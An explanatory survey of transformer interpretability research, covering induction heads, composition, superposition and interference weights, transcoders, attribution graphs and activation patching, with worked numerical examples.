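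Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading the billions of entries in the OV table $M$. A vector $v$ over the vocabulary is an eigenvector of $M$ if $vM = \lambda v$, which means that attending to this mixture of tokens adds $\lambda$ times the same mixture to the logits. Copying should make most eigenvalues positive, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. The calculation takes little compute because $M$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 64×64 matrix. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree.

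The test can be misleading, as a vocabulary of two tokens shows. Suppose the OV table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. A matrix's eigenvalues sum to the same number as its diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked that the diagonal entries and their own reading of the tables led to the same conclusion. Copying can also be looser than repeating a token. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which a model needs to choose "her" after "princess".

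"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. The algorithm is understood, but it has too many coefficients for anyone to hold in mind. Some coefficients are also hard to interpret separately. For example, a head may have a zero where one would expect a large entry, because another head already produces that effect.

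### Composition in two layers

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can read what heads in the first layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output.

| Type | What the later head forms from the earlier head's output | Effect | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | Its query | Changes where it attends | $W_{OV}^{(1)} W_{QK}^{(2)}$ |
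| K-composition | Its keys | Changes where it attends | $W_{QK}^{(2)} \big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^\top$ |
| V-composition | Its values | Changes what it copies | $W_{OV}^{(1)} W_{OV}^{(2)}$ |

V-composition adds a new kind of term to the logits. If the first head moves something from position $j$ to position $k$ and the second moves it on from $k$ to $i$, the pair contributes

$$\sum_j \big(A^{(2)} A^{(1)}\big)_{ij}\; t_j W_E W_{OV}^{(1)} W_{OV}^{(2)} W_U$$

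where $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ are the two heads' tables of attention proportions. This has the same form as the term for a single head, with the products of the two heads' matrices in place of one head's own. Loftus and colleagues describe heads as being, in a sense, closed under multiplication. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 virtual heads, in addition to its 24 ordinary heads and the bigram path.

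Q- and K-composition change the attention proportions without adding terms to the logits. They can produce attention patterns that no first-layer head could, because the second head's attention can depend on the information an earlier head added at a position as well as on the token there.

To see which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared the size of each matrix product with the sizes of its factors. For K-composition the score is

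$$\frac{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^\top \big\rVert_F}{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \big\rVert_F\, \big\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \big\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the first head writes only in directions that the second head's keys ignore. Random matrices also overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the score expected by chance. In the two-layer model they examined, only one first-layer head seemed to compose strongly with anything. It mostly attended to the preceding token, and several second-layer heads read its output through their keys.

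They later found an error in this calculation. Their software had reordered the matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not this norm. The corrected scores confirm the role of the first-layer head but show more composition elsewhere. Two of the second-layer heads also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

### An induction head, step by step

These second-layer heads are induction heads. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. For example, after the four tokens "Vera Holt waved Vera", the model should predict "Holt". If the name is invented, bigram statistics from training don't help.

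1. The embedding matrix $W_E$ puts a vector for each token into the stream at positions 1 to 4.
2. In the first layer, the $W_{QK}$ of the previous-token head makes each position attend to the one before it. Its $W_{OV}$ copies what it finds there. Position 2 now holds "Holt" and also a record that the preceding token was "Vera". Position 3 holds "waved" with a record of "Holt", and position 4 holds "Vera" with a record of "waved".
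3. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms a query from the current token, "Vera". Its key matrix $W_K$ reads the records left by the first-layer head. The query therefore matches position 2, where the record says "Vera".
4. The induction head's $W_{OV}$ copies the token at position 2, and $W_U$ turns this into a higher logit for "Holt".

The match in step 3 uses K-composition. The relevant part of the attention score is an entry of another vocabulary-by-vocabulary table,

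$$W_E\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, \big(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)^\top W_E^\top$$

with the current token as its row and the token before the attended position as its column. For induction to work, the entries where the two are the same token must be large.

Suppose the matching position, position 2, gets a score of 5, the other three get 0, and full attention to a token raises its logit by 4. After the softmax, position 2 receives 98% of the attention, so the head adds about 3.9 to the logit of "Holt". If we remove the previous-token head, all four scores become 0 and each position receives a quarter of the attention. The induction head then adds 1 to "Holt", 1 to "waved" and 2 to "Vera", which occurs twice. The previous-token head therefore has a total effect of about 2.9 on the logit of "Holt", even if its direct contribution is zero.

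Gradients would underestimate this effect. At 98% attention the softmax is nearly flat, so small changes in the score barely affect the attention. Multiplying the score of 5 by its gradient predicts a loss of only 0.4 if the match disappears. Elhage and colleagues mention this as a case where gradient-based attribution could hide the importance of the token before the attended one.

### The evidence for induction heads

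The most demanding test of the behaviour used sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary text contains nothing like these sequences, and knowing which words tend to follow others doesn't help predict them. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier repetition. This supports the description of what the heads do, but other mechanisms could produce the same attention.

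Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues again to check the mechanism. If their account is right, an induction head's OV table should copy tokens and the K-composition table above should match identical tokens, so both tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. The researchers had picked out these heads for their high composition scores, but this does not make the argument circular, because the score measures only the size of a product. There was no reason for the eigenvalues to be positive unless the heads were doing something like induction.

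They also wanted to know whether the virtual heads mattered, since many terms that are negligible separately could still add up to something. An ordinary ablation can't remove a virtual head without also removing the two real heads that form it. Their solution was to run the model several times with the attention proportions frozen at their original values:

- In one run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream instead. The loss from this run reflects only the bigram path.
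- In the next, they added the outputs saved from the run before, which the heads had computed from the embeddings alone. This includes every path through at most one head.
- Each further run allows paths through one more head, until the result matches the full model.

The difference in loss between two successive runs is the marginal effect of the longer paths included in the later run. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the improvement came from single heads, especially those in the second layer.

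The ablation shows that chains of copying are short in this model, but it doesn't show that the heads work independently. Freezing the attention proportions keeps all the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the experiment attributes successful induction only to one second-layer head, even though that head needs the previous-token head to find the right position.

There is now good evidence that similar mechanisms exist in much larger models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined the attention heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found induction heads throughout its layers. Those in early layers often repeat tokens literally, while later ones match more loosely. In a poem, one later head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

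Luger and colleagues also traced a case of K-composition in a passage about Zambia. An earlier head copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the word "a". A later head, which responds to a mismatch between countries, attended strongly to that "a" from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries they tried, the median was 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original attention.

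### The number of paths

The 67-million-parameter model would have 2,401 paths without its MLPs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the same count gives

$$13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

The model adds everything up layer by layer, so running it doesn't require listing the paths. But the number of paths matters to anyone trying to explain the output by reading the terms. About three-quarters of the paths go through heads in at least 11 of the 12 layers, and only 9,649 go through two heads or fewer.

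Explaining the attention proportions themselves would add many more terms. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and each is a sum over paths. For a head in the last layer, the query and key each have $13^{11}$ paths, which gives about $3 \times 10^{24}$ pairs of paths.

### MLPs

MLPs hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers, and the expansion can't pass through them. It does work up to the point where a neuron applies its nonlinear function. In a one-layer model, the input to a neuron with input column $w_{\text{in}}$ is

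$$t_i W_E w_{\text{in}} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; t_j W_E W_{OV}^h w_{\text{in}}$$

so we can read off how much each token excites or inhibits the neuron, either directly or through a given head. The neuron's effect on the logits is also linear in its activation. But the activation itself can't be divided among the paths, as the earlier ReLU example showed. In deeper models, the activation of one neuron becomes part of the input to the next, and the problem compounds.

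Elhage and colleagues suggest stopping at each neuron and treating it as a unit, as Olah and colleagues did with image classifiers. This only helps if we know what the neurons mean, and Elhage and colleagues had little success finding out. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, many of which responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They add that analysing attention alone must cover less than the remaining third of the parameters, because many heads exchange information with MLPs.

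### Whether a head is the right unit

The expansion also assumes that it makes sense to give each head a single term. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does at least three unrelated things. It connects the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one to help work out the width of a line. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. When connecting the tokens of a year, the head unexpectedly attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

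A head with several roles is less of a problem than a neuron with several meanings, because a head can write in many directions and so keep its roles separate. A neuron can write along only one direction, so other neurons are needed to determine which meaning applies in later layers. When a head has several roles, its OV table may be a sum of several simpler tables, and the task is to separate them. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some computations are spread over several heads, though they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

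### Do most of the paths matter?

A sum of $10^{13}$ terms could still be readable if a few terms accounted for nearly all of it. One reason to expect this is that each head reads from and writes to a small part of the stream, so two heads can easily have no effect on each other. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, most pairs of heads overlapped less than random matrices would, at least before the correction. Also, a long path contributes only if every head along it reads what the previous head wrote. The image classifiers that Veit and colleagues studied also relied mainly on short paths, but this may not be true of large language models.

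*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) provides more direct evidence from GPT-2 on sentences like the one about John and Mary. It found that, in a suitable basis, an attention score usually breaks down into a few terms. The paper uses these terms to draw a graph of which earlier heads influence where later heads attend, and most of the connections in the graph affected the model's performance on the task. This is encouraging because it concerns Q- and K-composition, which the ablation by path length left out. However, the paper tested only one narrow task, and different terms may matter on other text.

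In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a model's behaviour on text in general. They trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP and 2.9 million parameters, then replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wide layer trained to imitate it using units that are easier to interpret and mostly inactive on any one token. They multiplied out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder units and logits, about 331 million in total, and estimated how much removing each one would change the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

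Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Most virtual weights therefore barely affect average performance. However, each virtual weight is a single link, and a one-layer model has no long paths to test. An average over all text could also hide a weight that is crucial for a rare behaviour.

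The remaining 15% is still about 50 million virtual weights, or 17 times as many as the model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of all the virtual weights, roughly one per model parameter, performance suffered badly. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights reduced the loss on average, although usually by very little. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights could account for 90% of the total benefit, if the effect of removing many at once equals the sum of the effects of removing each one. They suspect that the problem is describing the model in terms of tokens and transcoder units, and that the same computation might look much sparser in another basis.

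## Can circuits be read directly from the weights?

Most of the 331 million virtual weights studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* barely affect the model's predictions, but some of these are large, so anyone reading the weights would mistake them for important connections. They exist because a transformer's residual stream carries many more features than it has dimensions.

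### How superposition works

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. If $x$ holds the features and $W$ has one row for each of them, the network computes

$$x' = \text{ReLU}\big(x\,W W^\top + b\big)$$

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, it stored more than two, with some overlap between them.

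The neatest way to fit five directions into a plane is to point them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction then has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.31 with each neighbour and −0.81 with each of the other two. Suppose the bias $b$ is −0.31 for every feature. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the network returns 0.69 for it and zero for the rest, because the bias and the ReLU remove the overlap. But if the first and third are both active with a value of 1, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and comes out as zero, while the second, which is inactive but lies between them, comes out as 0.31. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rarely active together.

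The same thing can happen in an MLP that needs more features than it has neurons, which would explain polysemantic neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggest that trained networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones, but they say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

### Interference weights

The pentagon network has 10 parameters and 25 virtual weights between its features. Five of these connect a feature to itself, which is all the task requires. The other 20 connect unrelated features and exist only because five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They remain even when we know the features perfectly. We can't set one to zero on its own, because each of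 the 10 parameters affects several of the 25 virtual weights.

Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two copies of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In another network, trained to compute a more complicated function of 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have separated them.

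One can define interference by comparing each weight with the weight that an ideal network without superposition would have, or by removing the weight and seeing whether the loss gets worse. The rest of this section uses the second definition, under which a virtual weight is interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

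Olah, Turner and Conerly describe their results as preliminary and have low confidence in them. They note that interference weights describe real connections in the model, and mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. So a weight that does nothing useful on ordinary text might still help explain the model's response to a strange prompt.

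### Transcoders

To look for interference between features, we first need to find the features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this for MLPs with transcoders, the wide imitations mentioned earlier. Given the MLP's input $x$, a transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

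Training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate imitation and the second penalises activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units but a worse imitation. Researchers call these units features because they hope each one stands for a single thing.

Sparse autoencoders, a related tool, reconstruct activations instead of imitating a layer. They can find features before and after an MLP, but the connection between two such features runs through a great many neurons, whose responses depend on the input. It may therefore be strong on one prompt and absent on another. A transcoder replaces those neurons. If $d_i$ is the output row of feature $i$ and $e_j$ is the input column of feature $j$ in a later layer, then feature $i$ contributes

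$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ at the same position. The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product is a virtual weight and doesn't.

This sometimes lets researchers work out what a feature does without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the embedding matrix by the input column of a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small to see how strongly each token directly activates the feature. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames. Transcoder features also seem reasonably easy to interpret. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

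However, these weights belong to the transcoder, not the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) objects that methods based on learned features produce readable circuits by abstracting away complex computations. It proposes instead to train models whose own weights are mostly zero.

### Attribution graphs

Most features are inactive on any one prompt, and an inactive feature contributes nothing through its virtual weights, however large they are. Explaining one prompt at a time therefore avoids much of the interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly say this was their team's main reason for studying attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which they applied to an 18-layer research model and to Claude Haiku 3.5:

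1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and helps imitate the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record its attention proportions and normalisation scales. Build a copy that holds these fixed and uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. On this prompt, the copy now gives exactly the same output as the model.
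3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the linear paths between them, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the nonlinear function.
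4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand, then suppress or amplify a group in the original model to test whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Step 4 has to count indirect influence as well. Let $M$ be the matrix of edge strengths, ignoring signs and scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1. Its square covers paths of two edges, its cube covers paths of three, and so on, so the total influence of each node on every other is

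$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

One of their examples is Haiku completing "36+59=" with "95". Some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these promote sums ending in 5. Others estimate that the sum is around 92. Together, the two pathways select 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, by setting them to the negative of their normal values, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the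 two pathways, but it wasn't enough to predict the exact effect of each intervention.

A cross-layer transcoder also shortens the graphs. Because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, several layers may have to amplify the same information to keep it readable. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path through seven features that all meant Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the model does this, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism. Some work still uses per-layer transcoders, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

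### How faithful the graphs are

The error terms guarantee the match in step 2, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Without those terms and with attention running normally, the 10-million-feature transcoder gave the same top next token as the 18-layer model on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts on which the model was correct but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

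In the graph, each error term becomes an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation that reaches an error node stops there. In one example graph, paths starting at the prompt's tokens accounted for 61% of the influence on the output, and error nodes accounted for the rest. With per-layer transcoders, the tokens' share was only 37%. On unusual text, error nodes can make up most of the nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals and misspelled words to ask Haiku to write malware, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

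The researchers also removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement is almost automatic, because the experiments also held attention fixed and direct effects were therefore nearly certain to match the predictions. The real evidence comes from effects that travel through intermediate features. When the researchers disturbed the copy and the original model in the same way, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

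Fixing the attention proportions has the same drawback here as in the attention-only models. For an induction head, the graph shows an edge from the copied word to the output but not the match that directed the head to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention through interactions between features and adds the results to the graphs.

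Other groups have checked the method on their own models. Anthropic released software for it, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

A graph for one prompt doesn't show what a feature does on other prompts. Finding that out requires the virtual weights, where interference is again a problem. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes names of games in the 18-layer model and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a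 significant proportion joined features that were never active at the same time.

They therefore tried scaling each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, and the averages are over many tokens. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. A simpler version averages the source's contribution over the tokens on which the target is active. If two features are never active together, their score is zero. For the game feature, the highest-scoring connections made much more sense than the largest raw weights.

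However, besides removing interference, this score promotes many tiny weights between features that happen to be active together. It also fails on inhibition. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress features for "can't answer". If the suppression always succeeded, the two groups would never be active together, and an essential connection would score zero. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by limiting the analysis to a narrow task, two-digit addition. Most of the virtual weights between features active on that task were interpretable without reweighting.

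### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Co-activation shows whether a connection can act, but not how it affects the output. Turner, Wu and Batson made their one-layer model small enough to measure this effect. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every path is a fixed product of matrices once the 4,096-feature transcoder replaces the MLP. They count the 1,024 context positions as inputs alongside the tokens, which gives 5,120 inputs and six families of virtual weights.

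| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

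A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. If the weight adds a vector $a$ to the logits and $p$ is the model's probability distribution over next tokens, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a\,F a^\top\big], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p^\top p$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix and the average is over tokens of text. This approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. It belongs to a family of second-order scores that engineers have long used to prune networks. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it reduces to

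$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

For example, a weight of 1 from an active token has an effect of 0.125 nats if the target token has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0005 nats if the probability is 0.001. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. For weights into features, Turner and colleagues recalculated the feature with the weight removed, so a weight also gets credit for keeping a feature switched off.

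A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. For a weight to a logit, the change on one token is

$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}[j \text{ comes next}]$$

where the last factor is 1 if $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. With $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.5$, removing the weight costs 0.62 nats when $j$ comes next and saves 0.38 when it doesn't. The weight is helpful on balance if $j$ comes next more than about 38% of the time.

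One case from the study shows how misleading raw weights can be. The model has learned to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. In the formula for $\Delta \ell$, the second term is therefore always zero and the first is negative, so this weight makes the loss worse whenever it has any effect. Other paths mostly outweigh it, so its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second. Since this connection runs from token to token, a badly chosen feature can't explain the misleading weight.

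Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. Another responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

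Effectiveness also helped explain a feature that activates on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these added up to a roughly constant amount once the researchers included the position information arriving through attention. The most effective and helpful weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention brings in evidence that the text is code, and the negative weights prevent that evidence from activating the feature on ordinary spaces.

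### Whether a better basis exists

In all six families, the most effective weights were helpful, and the best of them was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in its family. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 45% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, and removing even 85% raises it only slightly. Removing the least effective weights first works far better than removing the smallest first, but nobody could read the model that remains. Nearly half of the virtual weights are helpful on average, and those whose confidence intervals exclude zero still make up tens of percent of the total, or tens of millions of connections.

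About 8 million virtual weights, or 2.43% of them, account for an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, and reaching 99% would take about 45 million, or 13.6%. The 2.43% figure is based on only about 190 weights in a random sample of 7,765, so a few very helpful ones could shift it. If the 90% estimate held up when researchers removed all the other weights, and if most of the 8 million were easy to understand, the model would look considerably more readable than the count of helpful weights suggests.

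Turner and colleagues argue that a sharper score would make little difference, so they hope to find a better basis instead. For example, suppose each of 100 nouns makes each of 100 verbs more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 virtual weights, all helpful, but connecting them through one extra unit for "a noun came before" takes only 200. Their argument about the score is convincing, because pruning by effectiveness already gets down to a density close to the share of weights that are helpful. The benefit of a better basis is still a conjecture, since they haven't found one. Some of the density might also come from language itself, which contains millions of small regularities that don't reduce to a few rules.

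A basis would need to be readable as well as compact. The original 2.9 million parameters already generate all the virtual weights, except for what the transcoder changes, but their coordinates mean little. Splitting the parameters into subcomponents is another way to look for better units, though Turner and colleagues expect the subcomponents to interfere with each other in a similar way.

Their measurements also leave part of the MLP unexplained. The transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, so they added the remaining error back to the logits on every token and didn't score it. The loss figures for the pruned models therefore benefit somewhat from computation that no virtual weight describes.

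Because the model has only one layer, the study provides little evidence about how features build on one another. None of the six families connects a feature to a later feature, and such connections make up much of a large model's attribution graph. The model also has no induction heads, which need two layers, and no normalisation to make the strength of a path vary with the input. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of the interference might have disappeared with more training.

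Researchers also can't simply repeat the measurements on a larger model. The 30 million features for Haiku form hundreds of trillions of pairs, about a million times as many connections as Turner and colleagues scored. The 18-layer model has large weights between features that never occur together, which suggests that it has interference too, but nobody has measured how much of its loss those weights account for. A larger model has a wider residual stream but probably also represents more features, so its share of interference could be higher or lower than in the smaller model.

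## How do interventions find the parts that matter?

A large model has too many virtual weights to test, but it has only hundreds or thousands of attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers can change one of these, rerun the model and see how the output differs. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) works out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task it calls indirect object identification (IOI). On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

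### Activation patching

Activation patching requires a second prompt that lines up with the original but lacks the information behind the behaviour. For the IOI task, this can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". We run the model on both prompts and save every component's output. Then we run it on the original again, but overwrite one component's output with its output on the other prompt, and let all the later components recompute. If $S$ is the logit difference, $x$ the original prompt, $x'$ the other one and $c$ the component's output, the effect is

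$$S(x) - S\big(x;\ c \leftarrow c(x')\big)$$

This is the component's total effect, measured against one particular replacement. Testing each component takes one additional run of the model, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per pair of prompts, and more if we test each position separately.

The experiment also works in reverse. We can run the model on $x'$, restore one component's output from $x$, and see how much of the behaviour returns. Researchers call this denoising, and the original version noising. The two methods can give different results. If the model needs two heads together, noising either one does damage, but denoising only one repairs nothing. If either head is enough by itself, denoising one restores the behaviour, while noising only one does no damage because the other head still works.

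### Choosing the replacement value

The replacement doesn't have to come from a second prompt, and each alternative asks a different question.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros to test what the model would do if the component wrote nothing. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's usual output being roughly constant.

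Replacing an activation with its mean over reference prompts removes the information that varies between those prompts and keeps what they have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and a mean over IOI sentences would still have passed that information to later heads. They computed a separate mean for each sentence template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

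Resampling replaces a component's value with the one it takes on another prompt, to test what the model would do if that component had received the other prompt instead. The new value is one the component can produce, but what we test depends heavily on which prompt we choose. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a name with a random one, which tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name rather than how it produces the right name at all.

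None of the three replacement values is always best. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a search method on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The method did badly with values from other prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. The choice can also change a circuit's size. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that turns data points into formulas. When they required circuits to preserve its accuracy at producing logarithms, they found a circuit of 50 components using means and one of 84 using resampled values. When they judged circuits by logits instead, they found 47 components with either choice.

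### Path patching

Activation patching doesn't identify which later components carried the effect. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the connection between a sender, such as a head in layer 7, and a receiver, such as the query of a head in layer 9.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from the other prompt, and freeze all the other heads at their original outputs. Record the query that the receiver would compute.
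3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's query to the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 freezes the other heads so that the change can't reach the receiver through them. The method still recomputes MLPs, so a "direct" path may pass through them. After step 1, each sender-receiver pair takes two runs.

In the two-number example, the head had a total effect of 5. Isolating its two connections in the same way shows that 2 of this goes straight to the score and 3 goes through the neuron. The shares don't always add up to the total, because two paths can interact at a later component.

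Gao and Gao used a related method to study how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence after seeing a dozen labelled examples. They patched in activations from a prompt whose final sentence belonged to the other class, while holding a group of later heads at their normal outputs. Holding those heads fixed removed about 60% of the change in the answer, which means this share must normally pass through them.

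### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first made the final vector the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these attend to "Mary" and copy her name, so the researchers called them name movers. Two others instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

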